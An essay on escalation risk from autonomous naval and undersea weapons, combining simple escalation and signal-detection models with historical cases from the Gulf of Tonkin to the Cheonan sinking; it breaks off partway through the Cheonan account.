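A reader commenting on Ruhl's *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (2022), a report for philanthropists, asks whether the pace of escalation depends more on how long weapons take to arrive or on how long people take to decide. The answer helps identify which kinds of fighting are open to flash war, because automating the decision makes a large difference only where deciding is the slow part.

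Suppose a naval staff needs an hour to approve an attack on a target 100 nautical miles (185 km) away. An uncrewed submarine moving at 4 knots takes 25 hours to get there, so replacing the staff with software cuts the total time from 26 hours to 25. A cruise missile at 500 knots covers the distance in 12 minutes, so the same change cuts the total time from 72 minutes to 12.

The commenter expects flash-war dynamics in short-range fights, cyber conflict, propaganda battles and the use of lasers and other directed-energy weapons. The commenter thinks nuclear war is less likely to show them, because missiles take time to arrive and a government gains little by responding before it has to. It gains more by waiting for a second sensor to confirm the attack.

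An undersea duel at a few kilometres is a short-range fight, but it is unlikely to grow into a flash war because reinforcements travel at walking pace.

In reply, Ruhl accepted that physics limits the speed of war but added that a flash war can make a slower war more likely. In Ruhl's example, automated systems fighting in cyberspace accidentally intrude on the computers and communications that control nuclear weapons, and the victim mistakes the intrusion for preparation for a first strike. The automated fighting may be over by then, but the danger comes from how people respond.

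The undersea equivalent would be an exchange that destroys two vehicles in five minutes and then occupies two governments for a month. Premise 3 may rule out the automatic part of such a crisis, but it does not apply to how the governments handle it afterward.

### Two armed vehicles meet

In a hypothetical case, states A and B are hostile but not at war. Each has an armed autonomous vehicle in the same stretch of open ocean. Each vehicle has permission to fire on a threat and is scheduled to report home every twelve hours. The vehicles come within 5 km of each other.

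A's vehicle classifies the other as hostile and launches a torpedo. Nobody knows about this yet, including the government of A. The sound of the launch reaches B's vehicle in about three seconds, and its software fires back along the bearing. Both torpedoes arrive within about four minutes.

The explosions are the first part of the fight that outsiders can detect. Low-frequency sound can travel very far in deep water, reaching a hydrophone 100 km away in 67 seconds and one 1,000 km away in 11 minutes. The owner of several hydrophones can locate an explosion by comparing arrival times. The owner then knows when and where it happened, but not who was involved or in what order they fired. An automated weapon that responded to the sound would reach the wreckage after the fight was over.

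If both vehicles sank, the governments would have no sign of it until even later, when a scheduled report failed to arrive. Each might blame the first missed report on a fault and wait another twelve hours for the next. Twelve hours after its last message, a vehicle that can travel at 4 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 7,200 square nautical miles.

If A's vehicle survived, A's government learns within twelve hours that the vehicle fired and hit something. B's government has still heard nothing, and A can decide whether to admit what happened.

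No other armed machine ever receives both news of the fight and a target, so the fight ends with the two that began it. Premise 3 is most convincing in this case. The result depends on the setting, though. A third vehicle a few kilometres away might hear the launches clearly enough to shoot. A programmer could also make silence a trigger, for instance by telling vehicles to treat an area as hostile once a neighbour stops transmitting. That would let an attack spread without anyone detecting the attacker.

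### How many attacks each attack sets off

Let R be the number of further automatic attacks that each attack sets off. R is roughly the number of armed machines in range, times the chance that each detects the attacker well enough to shoot, times the chance that it then fires back without a human decision. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

- **Dense swarm in the air:** 10 machines × 0.8 detection × 0.5 automatic reply = 4
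- **Scattered vehicles under water:** 2 machines × 0.1 detection × 0.5 automatic reply = 0.1

If each attack provokes an average of four more (R = 4), one attack leads to 4, then 16, then 64, until the machines or their weapons run out. If R is 0.1, ten attacks provoke an average of one direct reply. Counting replies to replies, each opening attack then leads to an average of 1/(1 − R), or about 1.11, attacks in total, including itself.

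The small number of vehicles lowers the undersea figure as much as the water does. In the previous section's example, 625 vehicles were spread over 10,000 square nautical miles, which would put about six within 10 km of any given point. If the other numbers stayed the same, R would be 0.3. But a torpedo launch is noisy, and nearby vehicles might detect it far more often than the one time in ten assumed so far. If they detected it 80 per cent of the time, R would be 2.4. A stretch of sea crowded with armed vehicles could therefore support a spiral, at least until the vehicles had sunk one another.

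Filimonov and Sornette (2012) estimated a similar number from real financial data in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*. They treated each change in the E-mini's price as either a response to outside news or the offspring of an earlier change. Their "branching ratio" is the average number of direct offspring per change. If the ratio is below 1, every chain of reactions eventually dies out, but if it is above 1, a chain may grow without limit.

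The estimated ratio was about 0.3 in the late 1990s and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, after automated trading had expanded. During the flash crash it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95. By the same formula, each piece of outside news then led to about 20 price changes in all, compared with fewer than 4 in normal conditions. The market had fallen by a similar amount nine days earlier, when a credit-rating agency downgraded Greece, but the ratio had not changed significantly.

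So the estimated ratio was just below 1 during the best-known machine spiral. The estimate depends on the model, and Filimonov and Sornette had to scatter events randomly within each second because their data recorded times only to the second. Still, the estimate suggests that a navy should not treat an R of 0.9 as safe just because the chain would eventually end.

### What delay does to a slower spiral

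Four replies give the same R whether they come within a minute or over a month, but people could intervene only in the slower case. A model by Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician who studied the causes of wars, helps show what delay changes.

In Richardson's equations, a country's armaments grow in proportion to its rival's and shrink in proportion to their own cost, with a constant added for standing grievances. The version here leaves out the constant, measures hostility instead of armaments, and makes each side respond to old news:

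x′(t) = a·y(t−τ) − m·x(t)

The variable x is one side's hostility, and y is the other's. Hostility might mean how many forces a side has on alert and how freely they may fire. The left-hand side of the equation is the rate at which x changes. The delay τ is how long the news takes to arrive, a is how strongly each side reacts, and m is how quickly its hostility fades by itself. The second side follows the same rule with x and y exchanged.

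If a is smaller than m, hostility dies out whatever the delay. Suppose neither side's hostility has recently gone above some level L. A side that reached L would gain at most aL and lose mL, so its hostility would start to fall. If a is larger than m, two sides that have both been at L gain more than they lose, so hostility grows whatever the delay.

The delay does affect the speed of growth. When both sides grow together at a steady rate λ, the equation becomes λ = a·e^(−λτ) − m, and the doubling time is 0.693/λ. The table compares a strong reaction with a mild one, using m = 1 per day throughout. All values are illustrative.

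| Delay | Strong reaction (a = 2): time to double | Mild reaction (a = 0.8): time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 days | 3.5 days |
| 1 day | 1.8 days | 6.4 days |
| 7 days | 8 days | 25 days |

Over two weeks at these rates, hostility with the strong reaction would multiply by more than a million with no delay, by about 190 with a one-day delay, and by 3.4 with a one-week delay. The first figure is absurd as a forecast, because no state has unlimited forces to put on alert, but delay still slows the growth greatly. The growth stops only if people use the extra time to react less, which in this example means cutting a from 2 to below 1.

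One side may be able to stop the escalation alone. Hostility dies out if the product of the two sides' reaction strengths is smaller than the product of the rates at which their hostility fades. For example, if both fading rates are 1 and the sides react at 2 and 0.4, hostility dies out because the product of their reactions is 0.8, which is less than 1.

The right-hand column is less favourable to the sceptic's case. Delay also slows de-escalation, because each side keeps reacting to the other's earlier, higher level of hostility. A crisis that two restrained governments could halve in half a week takes more than three weeks to halve if their news is a week old.

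Slow information about a government's own forces can also cause instability. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, studied a version of the model in which each side's restraint also acts on old information. They proved that even a restrained pair becomes unstable once the delay is long enough, and that an earlier researcher, Hill, had put the threshold three times too high. For two identical sides, their condition for stability is τ < π/(2(a + m)), where τ is the delay. With a = 0.8 and m = 1, the limit is about 0.87 days, or 21 hours. Beyond it, each side corrects too late and overshoots, and the swings get larger.

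A navy whose vehicles report once or twice a day is partly in that position, since it adjusts its posture to what they were doing many hours ago. Faria and Martynyuk go further and conclude that beyond some reaction time, peace is impossible even if both sides want it. That conclusion is too strong for undersea incidents because their model delays restraint as much as escalation, while a government can usually see most of its own forces and restrain them at once. Their paper is also a purely mathematical study of arms races and does not test its results against historical data.

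Real governments do not react smoothly or in proportion either. They may ignore several incidents and then respond violently to the next. The model also assumes that late news is accurate, which is doubtful under water.

### What would tighten the coupling

Better communication would make an undersea fight much less isolated. A relay buoy has a hydrophone below the surface and a radio antenna above it. A vehicle 5 km away could send the buoy a short acoustic message in a few seconds, and the buoy could relay it to headquarters by satellite almost immediately. News that took up to twelve hours to arrive in the thought experiment would take less than a minute, and would reach every computer on the network as well as the staff.

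Suppose ten armed ships, aircraft and vehicles share such a network, and each has a 90 per cent chance of receiving a usable target. If 5 per cent of them reply automatically, R is 0.45, and if 20 per cent do, it is 1.8. Poor detection kept R low without the network, even when half the machines could reply by themselves, but with the network only the rules on automatic fire can keep it low. The same buoy can also carry an order to stop, so a network makes intervention easier if someone is watching and has time to act.

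In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre distinguished 10,000 drones that each hunt for their own targets from 10,000 that cooperate. He also mentioned "self-healing minefields", in which the mines would adjust to fill gaps. A minefield networked in this way could respond across its whole width to an event at one end. The sceptic's comparison of uncrewed submarines to mines would then be much weaker.

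In *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context*, Panter, a political scientist and former US Navy officer, points out that most uncrewed ships and submarines now in development will work with each other and with crewed vessels. Panter therefore places the most serious risk at the level of the fleet. An intruder who breaks into one vessel's computers might move through the network to others, and disabling a single communications satellite might cripple a whole group. A side that suddenly finds either fleet weakened may see a reason to strike first.

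The division of labour between vessels adds to this, because many of the smaller American craft are meant to carry sensors while others carry the missiles. Sinking a few scouts could blind the ships that depend on them, which makes the scouts attractive first targets in a war. A side that loses one scout then has to consider whether it is the first of several. The sceptic pictures isolated vehicles, so that such a loss affects only one machine.

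Some of this mixing has begun. The commander of the multinational RIMPAC exercise in 2022, quoted in CIMSEC, an American online journal of naval affairs, described four uncrewed surface vessels that carried equipment for hunting submarines and relaying communications. The effect on escalation remains conjecture, as Panter says. A study by the research organisation CNA also found automated systems escalatory, but The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes the study as largely conceptual, without real cases to support it.

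An undersea loss could also set off automatic responses in faster kinds of warfare. No state has announced that it would answer the loss of a vehicle with an automatic air or missile strike, and there seems to be little reason to, since machines at sea often break down. An automatic response is more likely in cyber defence, where software might react to a vehicle's silence by locking every vehicle of that type out of the network, in case an enemy had captured its codes. The lockout would harm nobody, but it could take a large part of a fleet out of action within seconds, and officers who saw only the result might think that an attack had begun.

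People's decisions can spread an undersea incident to the surface and the air, even without a direct link between machines. After a vehicle disappears, a captain in the area may switch the ship's air defences to automatic, since a missile skimming the waves could leave less than two minutes to react. The other side, looking for its own missing vehicle, sends patrol aircraft into the same waters and puts its own ships on automatic. Ruhl worried that a flash war could lead to a slow one, but here a slow undersea incident creates the conditions for a fast fight on the surface and in the air.

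## Contacts that nobody can identify

According to premise 4, people use the slow pace of an undersea incident to check what happened and hold back. Checking usually starts with a contact, which doesn't establish whether anything is there, what it is, whose it is, or what it is there to do. Damage of unknown cause raises the same questions.

Answering one question about a contact may not help much with the next. An echo that holds a steady course against the current probably comes from a vessel, but identifying the type takes several observations or a camera. The owner is harder to establish, because a recording identifies a submarine only if somebody has recorded that class before, and several navies may operate the same class. Sensors can't measure intent, so people infer it from how the vessel moves, from intercepted messages, and from what they already believe about the other side.

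### False alarms and second looks

A sonar must pick out faint sounds from changing background noise, so someone has to set the threshold for an alert. Raising it reduces alerts from waves, shrimp and fishing boats but lets more quiet vessels go undetected. Stefanick calls this trade-off unavoidable and argues that better signal processing cannot fully make up for quieter submarines and a noisier sea.

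Suppose a seabed sensor guards the approach to a naval base. On any given night, there is a 1 per cent chance that a rival state's vehicle comes within range. The sensor has an 80 per cent chance of raising an alert if one does, and a 5 per cent chance if none does. That would be quite a good sensor, because if it made a thousand decisions an hour over a ten-hour night, keeping to that 5 per cent would mean raising a false alert only about once in 200,000 decisions.

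In 1,000 such nights, a vehicle appears on 10, and the sensor detects it on 8 of those. On the other 990 nights, the sensor raises about 50 false alarms. Only 8 of the 58 alerts are real, so an officer who receives an alert should put the chance of a vehicle at about 14 per cent.

Before any alert, the odds that a vehicle is present are 1 to 99. An alert is 16 times as likely with a vehicle there as without one (80 ÷ 5), so it raises the odds to 16 to 99. If a second sensor, equally good and independent of the first, also raises an alert, the odds become 256 to 99, or a 72 per cent chance. If the second sensor detects nothing, the chance is about 3 per cent.

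Moving the threshold doesn't remove the need for a second look. If the noise follows a bell curve, the same sensor could catch 95 per cent of vehicles, but it would raise false alarms on 20 per cent of empty nights. A single alert would then mean only a 5 per cent chance of a vehicle. With false alarms on just 1 per cent of empty nights, the sensor would miss 44 per cent of vehicles, and most alerts would still be false.

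This is the sceptic's strongest case, because a slow tempo leaves time for a second look. A vehicle at four knots takes five hours to cover the last 20 nautical miles (37 km) to the base, which is long enough to send a patrol aircraft or a boat with a different sonar. An air-defence crew with two minutes to act on the same 14 per cent has to guess.

The jump to 72 per cent requires the two looks to be independent, which they are not if both use the same sensor through the same water. Suppose half the false alarms come from random noise and half from something permanent, such as a wreck, that sets off the sensor on every look. A second alert then raises the chance of a real vehicle only to 20 per cent. A third lowers it to 17 per cent, because the wreck triggers the sensor every time and a real vehicle only four times in five. Waiting helps if it brings a different kind of evidence. Even then,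 the choice of sensor matters, because an aircraft's magnetic detector would not react to a layer of warm water that causes a false echo, but it would react to a steel wreck.

The starting estimate can also be wrong. If the officer puts the chance of a vehicle tonight at 10 per cent because of an intelligence warning, a single alert raises it to 64 per cent. If the warning is mistaken, the officer will find the next false alarm much too convincing.

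### The Gulf of Tonkin, 4 August 1964

Something like this happened to two American destroyers off North Vietnam. North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked one of them, USS Maddox, on 2 August. Two nights later, Maddox and USS Turner Joy reported a second attack that never took place. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a history written for the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence service, Hanyok reconstructed the night from intercepts and naval records. The times below are local.

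At 18.15 an American listening post warned that the North Vietnamese navy might be planning an operation against the destroyers that night. The intercepted message was about moving boats that had been damaged on 2 August. A second American station translated the same message and reported a refuelling. But Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, did not know that the warning was one unit's interpretation, and passed it on as news of an imminent attack.

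Radar contacts began appearing at about 20.00, in stormy weather. At 21.37 one of them seemed to turn away 6,200 yards (5.7 km) from the ships. Officers aboard Maddox took this for the turn a boat makes after launching a torpedo, although North Vietnamese boats were supposed to launch from less than 1,000 yards. The destroyers opened fire at about 21.40 and kept manoeuvring and shooting on and off until 23.35. They fired more than 300 rounds and dodged what their crews believed were over two dozen torpedoes.

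Herrick and the other officers eventually worked out what had caused most of the torpedo reports. When a destroyer turned hard, its rudders reflected the noise of its own propellers, which the sonar operators mistook for a torpedo. Each turn to avoid a supposed torpedo therefore produced the sound of another and a reason to turn again, without any action by an enemy. Two dozen reports with the same cause were little better evidence of an attack than a single report.

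The better evidence pointed against an attack. Turner Joy's sonar detected no torpedoes all night. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) reports that a pilot, James Stockdale, flew low over the ships for more than 90 minutes and saw no boats. Soon after midnight Herrick reported that many of the contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful" and suggested a "complete evaluation before any further action". He later partly reversed himself, saying he was certain the original ambush was genuine but could not estimate how many boats had taken part. He also proposed an air search for wreckage in the morning.

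President Lyndon Johnson had approved air strikes by about 02.00, less than three hours after the shooting stopped. Half an hour later the NSA issued a translation of what looked like a North Vietnamese report on the battle. Hanyok found that it combined two unrelated messages. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, at first advised holding the strike until there was "a definite indication of what happened", but the translation helped to change his mind. Shortly before 05.00 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the military chiefs settled on five pieces of evidence for the attack, two of which came from that translation.

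Strike aircraft took off at 10.30, less than 13 hours after the destroyers opened fire. Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution two days later, and Johnson used it to expand the war.

The commander on the scene had asked for a check, and there was time for one. The destroyers were out of danger, and waiting a day would have done little military harm. Officials in Washington spent the night asking questions, but by then they mainly wanted confirmation of a decision already made. Hanyok does not claim to know why Johnson moved so quickly, but notes that he was fighting an election against a hawkish opponent. More time might not have been enough, because NSA staff left nearly 90 per cent of the relevant intercepts out of their reports. Even NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), a reply to Hanyok, accepts that he strengthened the case that there was no second attack.

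This is strong evidence against premise 4, although Johnson may have wanted a reason to strike, and a government that wants one could probably find it in a less ambiguous situation too. Ambiguity made it easier for him to act, but it may not have been why he did.

### British attacks on false contacts in 1982

During the Falklands War, the Argentine submarine San Luis, a quiet German-designed diesel boat, spent several weeks near the islands and fired at British ships, but its torpedoes failed. British ships and helicopters used many torpedoes and depth charges against sonar contacts. They never hit San Luis, and most of what they attacked was probably whales, shoals of fish or wrecks.

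The crews had minutes for each decision, because a submarine within torpedo range might fire at any moment. They generally attacked without waiting for a better classification, which made sense in wartime. Let L be the loss from ignoring a real submarine and C the loss from attacking something harmless. If an attack would reliably prevent L, it is worth making when the probability of a submarine exceeds C/(C + L). If losing a ship is 100 times as bad as wasting a torpedo, that threshold is about 1 per cent, so an alert with a 14 per cent chance of being a submarine easily justifies an attack.

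In peacetime, C includes the risk of starting a war. If C and L are equal, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, so a commander in the earlier example should wait after one alert but could act after two independent ones. The British attacks are therefore weak evidence of how a navy would treat a doubtful contact in peacetime. They do show the danger to a third country's submarine or research vehicle that strays into a war zone, since the crews that attacked whales would have attacked it too.

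### Sweden's submarine hunts

Sweden had much more time. In October 1981 a Soviet submarine ran aground near the Swedish naval base at Karlskrona, so nobody could dismiss later reports as fantasy. Between 1981 and 1994, people reported submarines in Swedish coastal waters more than 6,000 times, according to Bellamy's *Furry clue in mystery of Baltic prowlers*.

The best-known hunt took place in October 1982 at Hårsfjärden, a bay with a naval base in the Stockholm archipelago. The following spring, an official commission blamed the Soviet Union. A later inquiry for the Swedish government noted that searchers had found no objects or photographs to prove it. The commission had relied on witnesses' sketches and interviews, underwater recordings and signals intelligence. At the end of 1987, the head of the armed forces told ministers that there was still no unambiguous proof of the intruders'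 nationality (Swedish government, 2001). In 2008, more than 25 years after the hunt, the military sent the Hårsfjärden recordings for another analysis, according to the Swedish Armed Forces' *New analysis of sounds from submarine hunt* (2008).

According to Brändström's (2000) *Minkar eller ubåtar i den svenska ubåtsjakten* ("Mink or submarines in the Swedish submarine hunt"), an observation with a new search system on 28 July 1994 led to further investigation. The investigators concluded that one of the sounds the Swedish military had used to classify earlier incidents as submarines probably came from swimming mink. The military then revised many of its earlier assessments. During the 1980s, Sweden had several times held the Soviet Union responsible for intrusions and had taken diplomatic action.

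The mink case shows how a large body of evidence can share one flaw. More hydrophones or longer recording would not have helped while analysts applied the same rule to the recordings. A different kind of sensor exposed the error. But Brändström notes that mink accounted for only one of two disputed sounds, and Bellamy reports that the authorities still believed that submarines had entered Swedish waters and deliberately damaged sensors on the seabed, though they could not establish who had sent the submarines.

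Sweden's hunt in the Stockholm archipelago lasted from 17 to 24 October 2014 and involved more than 200 troops, as well as stealth ships and helicopters, according to The Moscow Times (2019). During the search, the Swedish Armed Forces (2014) rated foreign underwater activity as likely, their second-highest grade, and stressed that they were not conducting an anti-submarine operation. In November they raised the rating to the highest grade, "confirmed submarine". The decisive observation came from their own sensors, according to the Swedish Armed Forces' *Confirmed submarine in the Stockholm archipelago* (2014), but analysts could not determine the intruder's nationality.

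In June 2016, some 19 months later, Sweden's defence minister said the crucial sonar signal had come from a "Swedish object". The Russian state broadcaster RT reported this in *Signal from Russian sub lurking near Sweden in 2014*. RT had an obvious stake in the story, but Swedish press reports relayed by The Moscow Times also describe an error, which the military or government kept from members of parliament for four months.

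Another piece of evidence was reinterpreted in April 2015, when the navy decided that a supposed submarine in a photograph was a civilian boat, whose owner had recognised it (Spinella, 2015). The retired naval officer who took the picture disagreed, telling a Swedish newspaper quoted by The Local that the boat was 10 metres long and what he saw was 20 to 30. At that point the armed forces still maintained that somebody had violated Swedish waters in October 2014.

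The Swedes also made the opposite mistake. Reuters (2016) reported that Swedish personnel saw a periscope during a drill in spring 2015 and assumed it belonged to one of their own submarines. They later realised that no Swedish submarine had been there and classed the sighting as a "probable submarine".

Sweden had time in all these cases and used it. Its forces dropped depth charges in the 1980s, but only in Swedish waters, and the disputes with Moscow remained diplomatic. This is the best historical support for premise 4, although Sweden was also a neutral country with strong reasons to avoid fighting a superpower. The cases offer less support for the idea that more time leads to correct identification. After a month of analysis in 2014, Sweden confidently reached the wrong conclusion, and some of the corrections took years, far longer than most crises last.

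### B-59 and the signals it misread

Four Soviet diesel submarines left their base near Murmansk for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each with one nuclear torpedo. The American navy hunted them during the missile crisis without knowing about the nuclear weapons. To signal a submarine to surface, its ships were to drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", and Washington sent Moscow a description of the procedure. The submarine commanders later said that they never received the description, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group in Washington. A chronology from the archive cites a book by an American naval veteran who wrote that headquarters did send it to them on 25 October. Even in that version, the crew of one submarine, B-59, at first thought that they were under attack.

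The destroyer USS Beale was one of the ships hunting B-59 on 27 October. At 16.31, according to the U.S. Navy's *Deck Log Book* (1962), it closed in on a contact that another destroyer had classified as a possible submarine. It dropped five hand grenades as a challenge at 16.59 and tried a sonar signal at 17.10. The log records no response to either. B-59 surfaced at 20.50.

Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, described the same four hours in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The batteries were nearly flat, the temperature was 45 to 50°C and men were fainting from the bad air. The explosions felt like a sledgehammer on a metal barrel. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff in Moscow. In Orlov's account, Savitsky shouted that "maybe the war has already started up there" and ordered the nuclear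 torpedo readied. He decided to surface instead after talking to two other officers, including Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff.

*U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that other submarine commanders doubt Savitsky gave such an order. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, an article in a naval history journal, also warns of far-fetched elements in recollections gathered 40 years later.

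A different version places the danger after B-59 had surfaced. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a 1997 talk, Arkhipov described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, switching on searchlights and firing their cannon. The captain's orders allowed him to use conventional weapons if attacked, so he had to judge whether this was an attack. Arkhipov thought a captain could easily have dived at once, and that nobody would then have asked whether the cannon fire had been aimed at the submarine. But the lights blinded Savitsky, and by the time he could see again, it was clear that the cannon fire was going past the submarine.

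Arkhipov did not mention the nuclear torpedo, but Ryurik Ketov, another of the commanders, did in an interview that the National Security Archive (2022) summarises. By Ketov's account, Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the way down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back.

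The accounts agree that Savitsky knew too little about the situation above him. Moscow had told the submarines to be on full alert, but their communications were unreliable, and the crews followed the crisis mainly through snatches of American radio broadcasts. When B-59 surfaced, one of the destroyers reportedly had a band playing jazz, which helped convince Savitsky that there was no war, something he could not have learned from what he heard under water.

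The Americans were patient by their own standards. They had orders not to attack and could wait for the submarine's batteries to run down. Meanwhile, the crew endured worsening air and more explosions, and received no news. If Orlov is right, Savitsky eventually used the time well by consulting his colleagues. If the crisis came on the conning tower, he had only seconds, and a blocked stairway may have mattered as much as anyone's judgement. The case only partly supports premise 4, because people did hold back, but the slow pace of the hunt had helped create the situation in which they needed to.

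In a cable of 3 November, which Burr and Blanton reproduce in part, an American task group commander described efforts to follow another contact, C-21. After about a week, the group's attitude had gone "from confidence to frustration to doubt". The commander still believed the original sighting was genuine, but later contacts had made it harder to tell what the group was following.

### What is harder to tell about an uncrewed vehicle

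The Americans could assume that B-59's captain had chosen whatever the submarine did. Intent is harder to judge with an uncrewed vehicle. Observers may not know whether it is armed, whether its owner can recall it, or whether it is doing what its owner wanted.

Weapons are difficult to detect from outside. A large vehicle may carry survey equipment on one trip and mines on the next, with the same hull and much the same sound. Suppose two independent alerts have convinced a naval staff that there is a 72 per cent chance of a rival's vehicle off the base, and that one in five of the rival's vehicles carries weapons. The chance that an armed vehicle is there is then about 14 per cent. The staff have done everything the sceptic asked, but on the most important question, whether an armed vehicle is there, they are no surer than they were after the first alert that any vehicle was there.

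Panter explains that a government in a crisis can make a threat more believable by giving up its ability to back down. For example, it might run a blockade with vessels it cannot recall, so that only the other side can prevent a clash. If a vessel has a remote operator, its owner can still back down. The other side may be unable to tell whether a vessel can be recalled, and the owner may falsely claim that it cannot while secretly keeping the means to stop it. Under water, whether a vehicle can be recalled may also change from hour to hour, since one that listens for messages every twelve hours is beyond recall for most of the day.

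A navy may not even know whether a vessel is uncrewed. Panter expects a long transition, possibly lasting decades, in which some vessels have crews only part of the time. A navy might attack a vessel it thinks is empty and kill people aboard. Its government would then have to persuade the other side that it had not meant to kill anyone.

Panter's most difficult problem is how to link a vehicle's behaviour to its owner's wishes. As a vessel becomes more autonomous, its actions become easier to trace to its programming, but it is harder to tell whether anyone intended a particular action, because the vessel may be following a default rule or making an error. A vehicle that turns towards a frigate might be starting the next leg of a planned search, reacting to the frigate's sonar, obeying an order from that morning or suffering from a faulty rudder. A frigate captain who knew that the vehicle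 had a crew could at least dismiss some of these explanations as unlikely.

The usual ways of identifying a contact and its intentions also work less well with uncrewed vehicles. Beale's crew challenged B-59 and waited for an answer. A vehicle not programmed to recognise such a signal would stay silent, and its silence would look like a refusal to answer. Panter adds that aerial drones return to base within hours, and engineers can then examine them for faults or signs of hacking, but ships and submarines stay out much longer. Until they return, their owner may not know whether a malfunction is an accident or the start of an attack.

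The two governments could talk, but that helps only if the owner knows what its vehicle is doing. If the vehicle last reported ten hours ago, an honest government might have to say it doesn't know why the vehicle turned, and a government that had ordered the turn could give the same answer.

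## Damage found late and blamed later

When a ship sinks or a pipeline bursts, something has happened, which isn't always true of a sonar contact, but it can take months to establish whether it was an attack and who carried it out. Premise 4 implies that governments will use those months to check the facts and hold back, but the record since 1898 is mixed. The United States went to war with Spain nine weeks after an explosion that was probably an accident, and in 1988 it struck Iranian forces four days after a mine crippled one of its frigates. South Korea took 55 days to conclude that a North Korean torpedo had sunk one of its ships, and then did not strike back.

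### The Maine, 1898

The American battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbour on the evening of 15 February 1898, killing 266 of its crew. Cuba was then a Spanish colony in revolt. President William McKinley had sent the ship there after a riot in the city, partly to satisfy Americans who wanted to intervene.

The explosion of the USS *Maine* did not immediately lead to demands for war, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Destruction of the U.S.S. Maine*. Spanish officials showed obvious concern for the victims, and most Americans, including the navy secretary, accepted that the explosion might have been an accident. The Command's *Remember the Maine! To Hell with Spain!* gives more weight to the newspapers, whose coverage produced public "hysteria" even though most political and military leaders did not find it plausible that Spain was responsible.

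A naval court of inquiry began work on 21 February. Part of the ship's keel had bent upwards into an inverted V, which the court took as evidence of a mine under the hull. On 21 March, 34 days after the explosion, it concluded that a mine had set off the ship's ammunition magazines, but said it had no evidence "fixing the responsibility" on anyone.

Fisher (2009), in *Destruction of the Maine (1898)*, describes what the court overlooked. Only a bulkhead separated the magazines from the coal bunkers, and damp coal can ignite on its own. American naval ships reported more than 20 bunker fires between 1894 and 1908. Less than three weeks before the explosion, another board had warned the navy secretary that such a fire could detonate a magazine. The court noted only that the Maine had never had a bunker fire. It did not ask for the views of the navy's chief engineer, who doubted there had been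 a mine. The navy's leading explosives expert had told a newspaper that the damage looked like a magazine explosion. Spain's own inquiry found no external cause, but the Americans would not let the Spanish investigators examine the ship.

In 1911 army engineers pumped out the water around the wreck, and a new board studied it. The board again blamed a mine, but it attributed the inverted V, the main evidence for the earlier verdict, to gases from the ship's own powder and put the mine about 45 feet (14 m) farther aft. Admiral Hyman Rickover's 1976 study, excerpted in History Matters' *Better Late Than Never?*, concluded that the cause was in all probability an accident inside the ship. A 1998 computer analysis found a mine still plausible, and Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battleship Maine* treats the question as open, though it calls the evidence for a mine thin.

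Once the court decided that there was a mine, the demand for action became overwhelming. McKinley reminded Congress on 11 April that responsibility "remains to be fixed", and *Maine, Sinking of the USS* credits him with trying to avoid war for a month after the finding. On 13 April, the House voted 311 to 6 to let him use force in Cuba. Congress later dated the war from 21 April, 65 days after the explosion.

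There was time for an inquiry, and the inquiry made war more likely. Rickover doubted that the same officers would have blamed a mine if the damage had occurred in a friendly port. He thought a finding of "causes unknown" might have prevented war, though the chance was slim. The revolt in Cuba had already brought the two countries close to war, and McKinley might have fought Spain even if the Maine had sailed home. The four weeks of investigation did not have the effect predicted in premise 4, although the case does not prove that the delay caused the war.

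### The Samuel B. Roberts, 1988

On 14 April 1988, late in the Iran-Iraq War, lookouts on the American frigate Samuel B. Roberts saw mines floating ahead in the Persian Gulf. The captain tried to back out along the ship's wake, but the frigate hit another mine nobody had seen. The explosion tore a hole about five metres wide in the hull, broke the keel and injured ten sailors. The crew kept the ship afloat, and nobody died.

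Nobody had seen who laid the mine, but the US Navy could identify a culprit within days because it had captured Iranian mines seven months earlier. In September, American helicopters had caught an Iranian vessel, Iran Ajr, laying mines at night, and the navy had seized it with mines still on deck. Divers found more mines near the damaged frigate, with serial numbers that matched those from Iran Ajr.

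On 18 April American forces attacked two Iranian oil platforms that served as military outposts, after warning the people aboard to leave. The Americans had planned a limited reprisal, but Iranian vessels and aircraft came out to fight. By evening the Americans had sunk a frigate and a missile boat and crippled a second frigate. Washington then called off another attack on the crippled ship. Two American helicopter crew and several dozen Iranians died that day.

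The mine had lain in the water and the investigation took days, but once the two sides met on the surface, the fighting grew beyond the original plan within hours. People ordered each step and stopped the fighting, so this was not a flash war. The case supports premise 4 only in part, because officials used the pause before the battle to check the evidence and then to prepare an attack.

The evidence was better than in 1898, though still incomplete. In a case Iran brought over the platforms, the International Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that the evidence of Iranian responsibility for this mine was "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It found that the attacks on the platforms were not justified as self-defence, but it also rejected Iran's claim for compensation. The judges found the evidence inconclusive even with a captured minelayer and matching serial numbers, which investigators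 will have in few undersea incidents.

### The Cheonan, 2010

The South Korean corvette Cheonan broke in two near the disputed sea border with North Korea on the night of 26 March 2010. Of the 104 people aboard, 46 died. Within two hours, another South Korean warship fired on a radar contact moving fast to the north. The military later decided that the contact had probably been a flock of birds.

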